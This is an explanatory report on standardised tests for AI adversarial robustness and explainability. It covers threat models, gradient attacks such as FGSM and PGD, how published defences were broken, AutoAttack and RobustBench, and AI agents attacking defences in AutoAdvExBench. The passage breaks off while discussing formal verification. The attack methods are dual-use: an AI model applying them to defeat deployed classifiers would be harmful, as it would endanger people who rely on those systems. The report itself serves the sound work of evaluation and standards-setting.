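# Standardised testing of AI systems for adversarial vulnerability and explainability: what it requires and why it is missing

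## What a standardised test is, and the two properties it should measure

A standardised test is a written procedure that lets different laboratories examine the same product and reach the same verdict. In a bicycle helmet test, for example, a technician drops the helmet onto an anvil at a fixed speed while a sensor in the dummy head records the deceleration. The helmet fails if the reading exceeds the standard's limit. A second laboratory testing the same model by the same procedure should get the same result, and neither laboratory has to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

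No standardised test is in general use for two properties of machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data. The first property is resistance to people who try to make the model fail, and the second is the ability to give a true and usable account of its outputs. A laboratory can run many experiments on an AI product, but no agreed procedure turns the results into a pass or a fail for either property.

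The EU's AI Act of 2024 already requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness but gives no metrics or thresholds, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues pointed out in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025). In *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2021), Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues found no generally accepted standards, criteria, methods or tools for auditing AI. Their group included Germany's federal office for information security and several of the TÜV companies, which test and certify products. Five years later, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) still describes evaluations that differ in their attacks, datasets, metrics and pass marks, so their results are hard to compare.

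### Testing, auditing and certifying

People use terms such as "testing", "audit" and "certification" loosely, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI certificates. The usual definitions come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Conformity assessment, the umbrella term, means demonstrating that something meets stated requirements. Testing means determining a characteristic of the object according to a procedure. Inspection means examining the object and deciding whether it conforms, and the inspector may rely on professional judgement where the requirements are general. Auditing means gathering information and evaluating it objectively to see how far the object meets the requirements. Verification means confirming, from objective evidence, that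 a claim about past events or existing results is true. Certification is a statement by an independent third party that conformity has been demonstrated.

In a test of a camera system that reads road signs, a technician alters a thousand photographs of signs in a prescribed way and counts the misreadings. In an inspection, an engineer studies the design and judges from experience whether it is sturdy enough for its job. In an audit, someone checks the maker's files to see whether the maker ran the attack trials it promised. In a verification, someone checks that the advertised score of 91 percent came from those trials. Certification comes last, when an outside body signs the certificate.

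Of these activities, only testing includes, by definition, a procedure for measuring the product. A maker can therefore hold a genuine certificate showing that it has a process for dealing with attacks, even if nobody independent has ever attacked the product. ISO lists test methods and management system standards as separate types of standard. A test method sets out how to measure the product, while a management system standard sets out how the organisation behind it should work. An audit cannot make up for a missing test method. As Owotogbe and colleagues describe it, a test produces observations about behaviour under particular conditions, and the auditor then judges whether the evidence is good enough for the stated objective. If the observations are weak, an honest auditor can only report that they are.

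Documents also differ in whether they set requirements. In ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and a product or laboratory can fail only against a "shall". An ISO technical report contains information but no requirements. By late 2025, the EU had adopted only one international document on AI robustness, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. It is a technical report, so no product can pass or fail it, and Tamponi and colleagues describe it as a highly generic overview of assessment methods for neural networks.

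### Five demands

A standardised test of an AI system's adversarial vulnerability or explainability needs a defined property to measure, a defined procedure, results that another laboratory can reproduce, an acceptance criterion set before testing, and evidence that the score predicts how the system behaves in use.

"Robustness" needs a more precise definition before it can be tested. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the technical report describes it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, and no laboratory can reproduce every circumstance. They split the idea into two questions, robustness of what and robustness to what. The answer to the first depends on what the system is for. A filter that selects videos for children should let nothing harmful through, even if it rejects some harmless videos. A shop may accept false alarms from a shoplifting detector as long as it catches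 most thieves. "Stable performance" therefore refers to a different measure in each case, and someone has to choose that measure before the test begins.

The **procedure** then has to fix everything that affects the result. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, note that the same model with the same inputs and nominally the same configuration can produce different outputs from one run to the next. Fixing the random seeds and software versions removes this variation, but often means that the system tested no longer resembles the one customers use. They therefore propose taking a baseline measurement with everything fixed, then measuring how far the result moves under controlled changes that imitate real operation. The procedure also has to specify how results are reported. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services,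 shows that UK guidance and the AI Act both recognise consistency checks but do not consistently specify how to report the differences they find. In the study's experiment, the same threshold flagged very different proportions of outputs in different configurations, though the researchers attach a caveat about how they extracted the scores.

For **agreement between laboratories**, measurement science has a ready-made model in the ISO 5725 series. As *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets it out, the result of trial *j* in laboratory *i* is

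$$Y_{ij} = \mu + L_i + E_{ij}$$

where μ is the general mean, *L* is the deviation peculiar to that laboratory and *E* is the error left over in the single trial. The spread to expect when different laboratories test the same thing combines the two sources:

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_r^2$$

Here σ_r² is the variance within a laboratory and σ_L² the variance between laboratories. In an invented example, one laboratory attacks an image classifier three times and finds that it still classifies 61, 62 and 63 percent of the images correctly. Another finds 47, 48 and 49 percent. Each repeats its own result to within about a point, so each could reasonably consider its test precise, but the standard deviation between laboratories, estimated roughly from these six figures, is about ten points. The most likely reason is that the second laboratory had better attackers. The remedy in ISO/IEC's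 laboratory standard is an interlaboratory comparison, in which two or more laboratories measure the same or similar items under conditions agreed beforehand.

The **acceptance criterion** is where the AI Act leaves the most open. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a proposal for turning the Act's requirements into automated checks, fills the hole with a threshold that the provider declares and justifies:

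$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

The baseline is the robustness that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the largest loss it declares tolerable, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard (a European standard that gives a presumption of legal compliance). If the floor is 80 percent, a provider that claims 90 percent and tolerates a loss of 5 percentage points has to reach 85 percent. The formula makes the choice visible, but a modest claim makes the test easier. A provider that claims only 70 percent has to reach just 80 percent, and the floor alone sets that threshold. Bisconti and Galisai expect such numbers to come from individual sectors, since a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

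A limit also needs a decision rule, the laboratory standard's term for a rule on how to account for measurement uncertainty. If the limit is 85, the measured score is 86 and laboratories typically differ by ten points, the rule must already establish whether that score is a pass.

The fifth demand is **evidence that the score predicts behaviour in use**. ISO/IEC calls this validation, which means showing that the requirements are adequate for an intended use. The standard gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. The laboratory doesn't simply assume that the method will work there. People often make that assumption about AI tests, although Bisconti and Galisai note that benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching and that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. This is probably the hardest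 of the five demands to meet, because a test can meet the other four and still measure something that doesn't matter outside the laboratory.

### Resistance to attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020) reproduces a typical one, a photograph of a school bus that a standard classifier recognises correctly. When an attacker adds a pattern almost imperceptible to humans, the classifier assigns a wrong label with high confidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes physical versions, such as printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs.

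The same field includes two other kinds of attack. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself, so the product ships with the fault already in it. In training data extraction, the attacker queries a finished generative model until it outputs pieces of its training data.

Random trials are a poor way to look for adversarial examples. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). An attacker deliberately looks for inputs that make the system fail, so the tester has to search for the worst case in the same way. This requires a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

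The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. A malware author, for instance, gains only if the detector classifies a malicious program as harmless. NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything, black-box attackers know little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Keeping a system's details secret gives little protection, since recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. The attacker's capabilities cover what they may change and what resources they have. Changes to images are usually limited by distance, so that an altered image x′ counts only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original, D measures the difference between the two and ε is the limit. One common choice of D is the largest change to any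 single pixel.

Without a threat model, as Carlini and colleagues argue, a statement that a model is secure is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. With one, it becomes a robustness claim: a statement that a named system keeps a named behaviour under named changes, to a named limit. Here is one in full, with invented figures:

> Version 2.3 of this road-sign classifier names the correct sign in at least 60 percent of the 10,000 images in a stated test set when an attacker alters the images. The attacker knows the model's parameters and defences, may change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and may compute for one hour per image on a stated machine. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer.

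The behaviour is naming the correct sign, the permitted change is 8 steps per pixel, the attacker knows everything, and the limit is 60 percent. Changing any of these produces a different claim. An attack that needs 9 steps per pixel does not refute the original claim, and neither do stickers on a real sign, because they alter a few pixels by far more than 8 steps.

Carlini and colleagues concede that such precise limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a model which fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. Failing such a test is therefore much more informative than passing it. NIST reports a case that supports this, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than optimising pixel patterns, so the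 detector's owner would have learned little about these attacks from a score on the claim above.

A deeper difference from the helmet test is that attackers improve their methods, while the anvil stays the same for everyone. Carlini and colleagues call robustness against an attacker a "negative goal", because establishing it would require showing that no attack within the threat model works, while a single successful attack disproves it. A tester who tries ten attacks and fails has learned only that those ten do not work, at least as that tester carried them out.

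### Explanations, true and useful

A bank's model turns down a loan application and the applicant asks why. At least four quite different things could count as the answer.

A feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as a loan applicant's income, existing debts or postcode, for its influence on the output. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the result, for example that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 300 euros more a month. A language model can also produce stated reasoning, a text that presents the steps towards its answer. Researchers produce the fourth kind of explanation by analysing the model's internals and trying to trace which intermediate computations led to the output.

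Any of these explanations can be true without being useful, and vice versa. Suppose the model turned the applicant down because of the postcode. "Your income was too low" would be clear and easy to act on, but false. A complete printout of the model's parameters and calculations would be true, but no applicant could use it. Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed. Usefulness depends on the reader. Hamon and colleagues observe that an end user, an engineering team and a certification body need different tools and approaches, and that an interpretable output is not necessarily a sufficient explanation in a medical or legal setting.

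A test of explanations therefore has to measure the two qualities separately, and existing definitions do not always help. Owotogbe and colleagues, for example, define explainability by whether the people concerned can understand a system's outputs or have them explained, but do not mention whether the explanation must be true. Hamon and colleagues err in the other direction when they write that a sound explanation guarantees that the correlations a model has picked up are causal. If a model relies on a spurious correlation, a faithful explanation will reveal it, which is why an auditor would want one.

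Faithfulness is also harder to measure than robustness. Anyone can see that an attack has succeeded when the classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign. But if an explanation attributes a decision to the postcode, checking it requires an independent record of what the model actually used, which usually doesn't exist.

### What the Joint Research Centre asked for in 2020

Calls for standardised tests predate the AI Act. In a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre dated 13 January 2020, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez recommended "standardized tests to assess the robustness of AI models", in particular to establish where a model can be relied on, given its training data, mathematical type and context of use. They also wanted good practice on known vulnerabilities to be published, and impact assessments modelled on those in EU data protection law. They asked developers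 to plan for explanations from the start of a design and called for recommendations linking technical interpretability methods to the explanations people need, but they did not propose a test of whether an explanation is true.

Hamon and colleagues wrote that nobody could give a strict guarantee against malicious actors, and that mathematical verification did not yet scale to large networks. They wanted a certification scheme to require results on external datasets that had not been used in training. They also warned that a good score on a test set full of obvious cases is little evidence of how a system handles ambiguous ones. Attackers had broken distillation, a training technique meant to make models less sensitive to adversarial examples, and defenders had then improved it. Hamon and colleagues expected this cycle to continue.

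They also asked whether certificates should expire for AI systems that keep learning from fresh data, since after a few updates such a system can behave radically differently from the one that went into service. That same year, ISO/IEC added "expiry" to its defined terms, which already included "surveillance", the repeated checking that keeps a statement of conformity valid. Bisconti and Galisai now propose that significant changes to a system should trigger a new evaluation under a rule written in advance.

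The distillation case also suggests that a test result should expire even if the model hasn't changed, because attacks improve. A classifier that legitimately passed in January can fail a test of the same claim in June because someone has published a better way of searching for adversarial examples. A rule that requires retesting only when the product changes would miss this.

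## Testing image classifiers by attacking them

Attack methods are most mature for image classifiers, so these models are a natural place to ask whether an attack can serve as a test method. For each labelled photograph in a test set, the tester searches the permitted changes for one that makes the classifier give a wrong label. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of photographs it still labels correctly. Many published figures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels and has a red, a green and a blue brightness value at every pixel, so an attacker can change 3,072 values.

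### Searching for the worst change

The search needs a number that rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. This number is the loss. The usual version, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. At a probability of 0.95 the loss is about 0.05, and at a probability of 0.05 it is about 3. The test then becomes an optimisation problem:

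$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here f is the classifier, x the original photograph, y its correct label and x′ the altered photograph. The constraint prevents any brightness value from changing by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, or eight steps on the standard brightness scale.

A tester with full access to the model can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each brightness value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

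$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

The tester runs the photograph through the classifier, computes the gradient, keeps only its signs, and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

A linear classifier shows how such small changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change shifts the total by only about 0.0003, but all the shifts point the same way, and together they come to

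$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

An attack can lower a photograph's score from 0.5 to −0.46, so that the classifier no longer labels it a "cat", while changing each pixel value by only about 3 percent of the brightness range, which is hard to see. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.017, so a tester who adds random noise learns little about what an attacker could do.

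For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst permitted change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it, with a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, to attack a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave largely linearly. That explanation has not held up well. According to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), a network's behaviour is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above therefore shows how small changes accumulate but leaves out much of what happens in a deep network.

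It also suggests a weakness of the single step. If the slope changes along the way, a direction computed at the start may be a poor guide by the end. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the slope each time. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out the procedure:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original photograph.
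2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every brightness value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then check the label.

In symbols, where the projection onto B is the setting back in step 4:

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}_B\left(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_i} L(f(x_i), y)\right)\right)$$

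A brightness value of 0.500, for example, may end anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531. If a step raises it to 0.535, the projection lowers it to 0.531.

Developers use the same search to make models more resistant to attack. In adversarial training, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates it, the developer looks for the worst permitted change to each training image and then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the altered images. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on single-step adversarial examples, its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still got 86 to 90 percent wrong.

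### What a failed attack proves

Let R be the true robust accuracy, meaning the share of test photographs for which no permitted change causes an error. Let R_A be the share that survives one particular attack A. Every photograph that A breaks is genuinely breakable, but A may miss others, so

$$R \le R_A$$

A measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true one.

This means laboratories can't settle a disagreement by averaging their results, as they ordinarily would. If two laboratories weigh the same object and get slightly different results, the average is usually a better estimate than either. But the two laboratories in the earlier example attacked one classifier and measured about 62 and 48 percent. If they used the same photographs and the same limit, the average of 55 percent is too high. The second laboratory has photographs that refute the first laboratory's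 figure, so the true value is 48 percent or lower.

Two attacks that both look competent can give very different accuracy figures for the same model. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran two versions of PGD on one published model, with the same photographs and the same ε. The model's accuracy was 89.48 percent under one version and zero under the other. The versions differed mainly in the loss they maximised.

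Cross-entropy can fail merely because a classifier's output scores are large. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 1,000, the largest score is still the largest, so every decision stays the same. But the probability of the predicted label now rounds to exactly 1, the computed gradient becomes zero, and PGD stops moving. The measured robust accuracy goes up even though the classifier's decisions haven't changed. Croce and Hein found a published model with nearly this problem, and they got a much more accurate measurement by dividing its scores by a constant.

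### Published defences that did not last

Many defences have looked strong because a gradient attack stalled against them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, using attacks that stayed within the limits the designers had chosen.

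Some defences contained a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attackers ran these defences forwards unchanged, but computed the gradient as if a smooth substitute had replaced that step. Other defences altered the input at random, so the gradient differed each time it was computed, and the attackers averaged it over many random draws. The designers of one random defence had dismissed such an attack as "computationally impossible".

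By 2020, nearly all designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences that illustrated different ideas, all from three leading conferences, and got around every one. The designers had often reused an attack tailored to an earlier defence without working out what attack the new defence required.

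One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as the defence's designers had used, but the loss jumped about and the attack seemed to succeed only by luck. They plotted the loss near a photograph and found that it stayed flat over tiny distances and then jumped, so the slope at any one point was useless. They therefore averaged the slope over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the photograph at each step, and 100 steps were then enough for the attack to succeed.

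| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under a tailored attack | Who broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding brightness as strings of zeros and ones, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all, plus adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |

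The defences in the first and last rows did worse than the 47 percent accuracy of adversarial training alone, one of the two approaches that held up against attack in 2018. The developers had trained those models against an attack that the defence itself had weakened, so the training never included a strong attack.

Some of the other attacks needed little mathematics. One classifier was so random that it misread an unaltered photograph 5 to 10 percent of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until it did. Another defence was reported to detect 71.4 percent of adversarial examples by checking whether the output scores behaved oddly under noise. Tramèr and colleagues built adversarial examples whose scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class and stayed stable under noise, and the detector caught none of them.

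No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This makes a standard hard to write, because the decisive step in each attack was an idea about one particular defence, and a written procedure can't easily tell a technician how to come up with such an idea.

A procedure can at least tell the technician when to distrust a result. Athalye and colleagues listed symptoms of a stalled attack:

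- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with full access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger ε does not lead to more successes.
- The attack falls short of 100 percent success even with no limit on the change, when the attacker could replace the whole picture.

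These checks need few resources and are easy to standardise. Athalye and colleagues warn that the checks may not catch every case, so a good score isn't confirmed by passing them, though failing one can invalidate it.

They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. They argue that if one defence takes ten times as long to break as another but breaks just as often, it is no more robust. But a laboratory has to stop somewhere, so a sensible standard would fix a computing budget for the test and require the report to state it, without assuming that real attackers will keep to it.

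### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The nearest thing to a standard battery is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed so that the tester has nothing to tune. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a photograph as broken if any of the four breaks it. They found that each attack sometimes fell well short of the best of the four on the same model:

| Attack | How it searches | Largest shortfall, in percentage points |
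|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on cross-entropy, with automatic step sizes | 89 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn | under 12 |
| Targeted FAB | A gradient search for the smallest change that causes an error | 59 |
| Square Attack | A random search of 5,000 queries that uses only the output scores | 70 |

The automatic step size starts at 2ε. At preset checkpoints the program halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if progress has stopped, and then continues from the best point so far. The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio, removes the scaling problem. It subtracts the correct label's score from the highest wrong score, then divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall:

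$$\text{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{1st}} - s_{\text{3rd}}}$$

If the scores are 8, 5 and 2 and the first label is correct, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 gives −3,000/6,000, which is also −0.5.

Croce and Hein then retested 49 published models whose output involved no randomness. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. For the remaining model, the designers' figure was 0.03 points lower, but their attack required far more computation. These results strongly support a common procedure, because a free program with no adjustable settings did better than nearly every team's tests of its own work.

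*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, presents a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. To keep the results reliable, the leaderboard accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Anyone can download most of the listed models and repeat the measurement with a single command.

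In the CIFAR-10 list that comes with the software, the top model labels 93.68 percent of unaltered photographs correctly and 73.71 percent under attack at 8/255. The best entries from 2019, 2021 and 2023 score 59.53, 66.56 and 71.07 percent under attack. An ordinary model without any defence scores 94.78 percent on unaltered photographs and 0.00 percent under attack. Defences have improved, but attackers can still cause the leading model to mislabel about one in five of all the test photographs by making changes that people barely notice. Sorting these tiny pictures into ten classes is also much easier than the tasks most commercial products face.

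RobustBench has much of what a test method needs. The property, the limit and the procedure are explicit, and a second laboratory can check the result. It ranks models without setting a pass mark, but a regulator could add one. The admission rules are a larger problem because they exclude products that add random noise to their inputs or clean them before classification, as commercial products may well do. If a standard copied these rules without saying what happens to excluded products, a maker could escape the test by adding a little randomness.

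AutoAttack also overestimates the robustness of some models. It left k-winners-take-all with 18.50 percent accuracy, against 0.16 percent under the tailored attack, although the two teams may have tested different trained versions. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an independent researcher's survey and testing tool, collects later cases. In some models, one part of the loss dominates the gradient and misdirects the search, and an attack designed for this problem did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, looked strong until researchers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples. Even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under certain training settings. This case is probably the most troubling for a fixed battery, because TRADES produces ordinary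 networks that the admission rules are not designed to exclude.

Developers may also adapt their defences to AutoAttack without making them much more robust. RobustBench therefore welcomes outside attacks and aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has credibly measured for each model. Its website says that adaptive evaluations are useful but slow, and that they "cannot be standardized by definition".

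### Can AI agents standardise the attacker?

That definition assumes that a person invents each attack. According to the short history in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best way to break most image defences was for a person to write and run code. The person worked out what to search for, and a gradient search then broke the defence. AI agents built on language models can now do part of the person's job.

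Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected published defences in *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well AI agents can attack them. They started from 612,495 papers and narrowed these down to 211 that proposed distinct defences and had public code. Most of the code still didn't run after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions, which left only 51 implementations from 46 papers. A testing laboratory would face the same problem, so a standard would have to require the maker to supply a working copy of the product.

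The benchmark also contains 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. For each defence, the agent gets the code, 1,000 photographs and a limit on how much it can change them, and has to return the altered photographs. An attack succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half. The agent had to run the defence, make it differentiable, try a single-step attack and then build an iterative one. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, it completed these stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences, respectively.

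Most of the failures thus came before any attack had begun. The models broke none of the 16 defences written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that this version does not have. A laboratory that relied on these agents would have rated the defences with the oldest code as the most secure.

Results improved quickly. In the final version of the benchmark, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published in July 2025, a combination of agents broke 87 percent of the course defences and 37 percent of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79 and 30 percent, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75 and 13 percent. Two models that perform almost equally on the course exercises can therefore differ by more than a factor of two on real code. Much stronger models have come out since, so 37 percent is best treated as a minimum. Even that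 result shows that Tramèr and colleagues' verdict on automation no longer holds for every defence.

Later work extends the approach to other targets. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes coding assistants that read the code of language-model defences and write attacks tailored to them. Talluri's tool, which tests conventional models, screens for hidden gradients and then chooses from a library of more than 50 existing attacks. This is easier to repeat than writing attacks for each defence, but it can't produce new ones.

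Whether this makes adaptive testing repeatable depends on the laboratory's verdict. If the agent succeeds, the classifier fails, and the laboratory has a set of altered photographs that caused the errors. A second laboratory can run the same classifier on them, check that the alterations stay within the limit and count the errors, without knowing how the agent found them. A fail is therefore almost perfectly reproducible if the model has no randomness.

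A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because another run of the same agent might take a different route and succeed, and a newer agent might succeed every time. A standard could fix the agent's version, instructions, tools, budget and number of runs, and count a photograph as broken if any run breaks it. Two laboratories should then get similar results, at least on average. But an agent fixed in 2025 would soon be a poor imitation of real attackers, and replacing it would make old and new scores hard to compare. Testers could instead run both a frozen agent, to compare scores over time, and the strongest available agent, to decide whether the classifier passes.

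*Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, a public website, lets readers browse the logs of agents' attempts on the individual defences in AutoAdvExBench. An assessor can tell from such a log whether the agent tried several serious attacks or used its budget dealing with a missing software function. A standard that uses agents should require these logs and should record no result for an attempt that never got the product running.

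### Do small pixel changes matter?

All these tests assume a limit on pixel changes that few real attackers would keep to, since even a single sticker on a road sign exceeds it. The value 8/255 is a convention from the research literature and isn't based on the risks of any particular product.

Robustness to small changes doesn't reliably carry over to other changes. Croce and colleagues showed that an undefended model correctly labelled 74.4 percent of photographs with heavy artificial fog, while three models with adversarial training correctly labelled 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 percent. Adversarial training helps on average across the full set of such corruptions, so fog is an unfavourable example, but a buyer who cared about fog would have chosen badly by relying on the leaderboard. Talluri reports on a comparison of 16 models under nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could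 choose the most damaging type of attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average scores had improved.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues replied in 2019 that a model which fails this test will almost certainly fail in realistic conditions too. Their argument is sound if the real attacker can do everything the simulated attacker can, and more. Someone who uploads a file to a content filter or an identity check controls every brightness value in it. That person can make the same small changes as the simulated attacker, so a model that fails the test has a weakness they can exploit directly.

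The reply is weaker for a camera in the street. An attacker with stickers can make large changes but can't set each pixel precisely, because distance, lighting and the camera will alter the values. Neither this attacker nor one who edits pixels directly can do everything the other can, so a model might fail against pixel changes and still read a defaced sign correctly. The 2019 argument therefore rests on the empirical assumption that models weak against one kind of attack are also weak against the other. That assumption may often be right, but a laboratory can't pass or fail a road-sign reader on that basis.

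Failing a test like AutoAttack could therefore be grounds for rejecting a product that accepts digital files, with the limit on how much an attack may alter an image chosen for that product. A camera system also needs trials with printed, photographed and weathered objects. In both cases, a system that survives the attacks may still be vulnerable to others, and ruling that out would take a mathematical proof.

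## Proving that no attack within a limit can succeed

Such proofs exist for some networks. In formal verification, the subject of the standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, a program called a verifier works out mathematically whether a network can give a wrong output anywhere in a stated region of inputs. It needs the network, the input region and the required output. For an image classifier, the region usually contains every picture within ε of a given photograph, and the required output is the correct label. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write the property to prove as

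$$\forall x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon: \quad \arg\max_j f(x')_j = y$$

where f(x′)_j is the classifier's score for label j and y is the correct label. The verifier answers "proved", or it returns a counterexample, meaning an input in the region that gives a wrong output. If it can establish neither in the time allowed, it answers "undecided".

### A network small enough to check by hand

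The following network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = h_2 - 2h_1$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the network accepts an input whenever y is above zero. At the input (1, 1), h₁ is 0, h₂ is 1 and y is 1, so the network accepts. An attacker may change each of the two numbers by up to 0.1 and wants the network to reject the input.

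Trying out inputs can't settle whether this is possible, because the region contains infinitely many. With interval bounds, the verifier instead replaces each number by the range of values it can take and carries these ranges through the network:

| | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each input | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₁ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| h₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
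| Lower bound on y | 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2 |
| True minimum of y | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With changes up to 0.1, y can't fall below 0.4, so a single pass through the network rules out every permitted attack. With changes up to 0.2, the lower bound is −0.2. The verifier has not found an attack but can't rule one out, so it returns "undecided".

The bound is too low because the calculation lets h₁ and h₂ take their worst values at the same time. In fact h₁ reaches 0.4 only at (1.2, 0.8), where h₂ is 1, and h₂ falls to 0.6 only at (0.8, 0.8), where h₁ is 0. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this the dependency problem and note that it can make the bounds for complex functions far too wide.

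The verifier can get a better bound by splitting the region according to the sign of x₁ − x₂:

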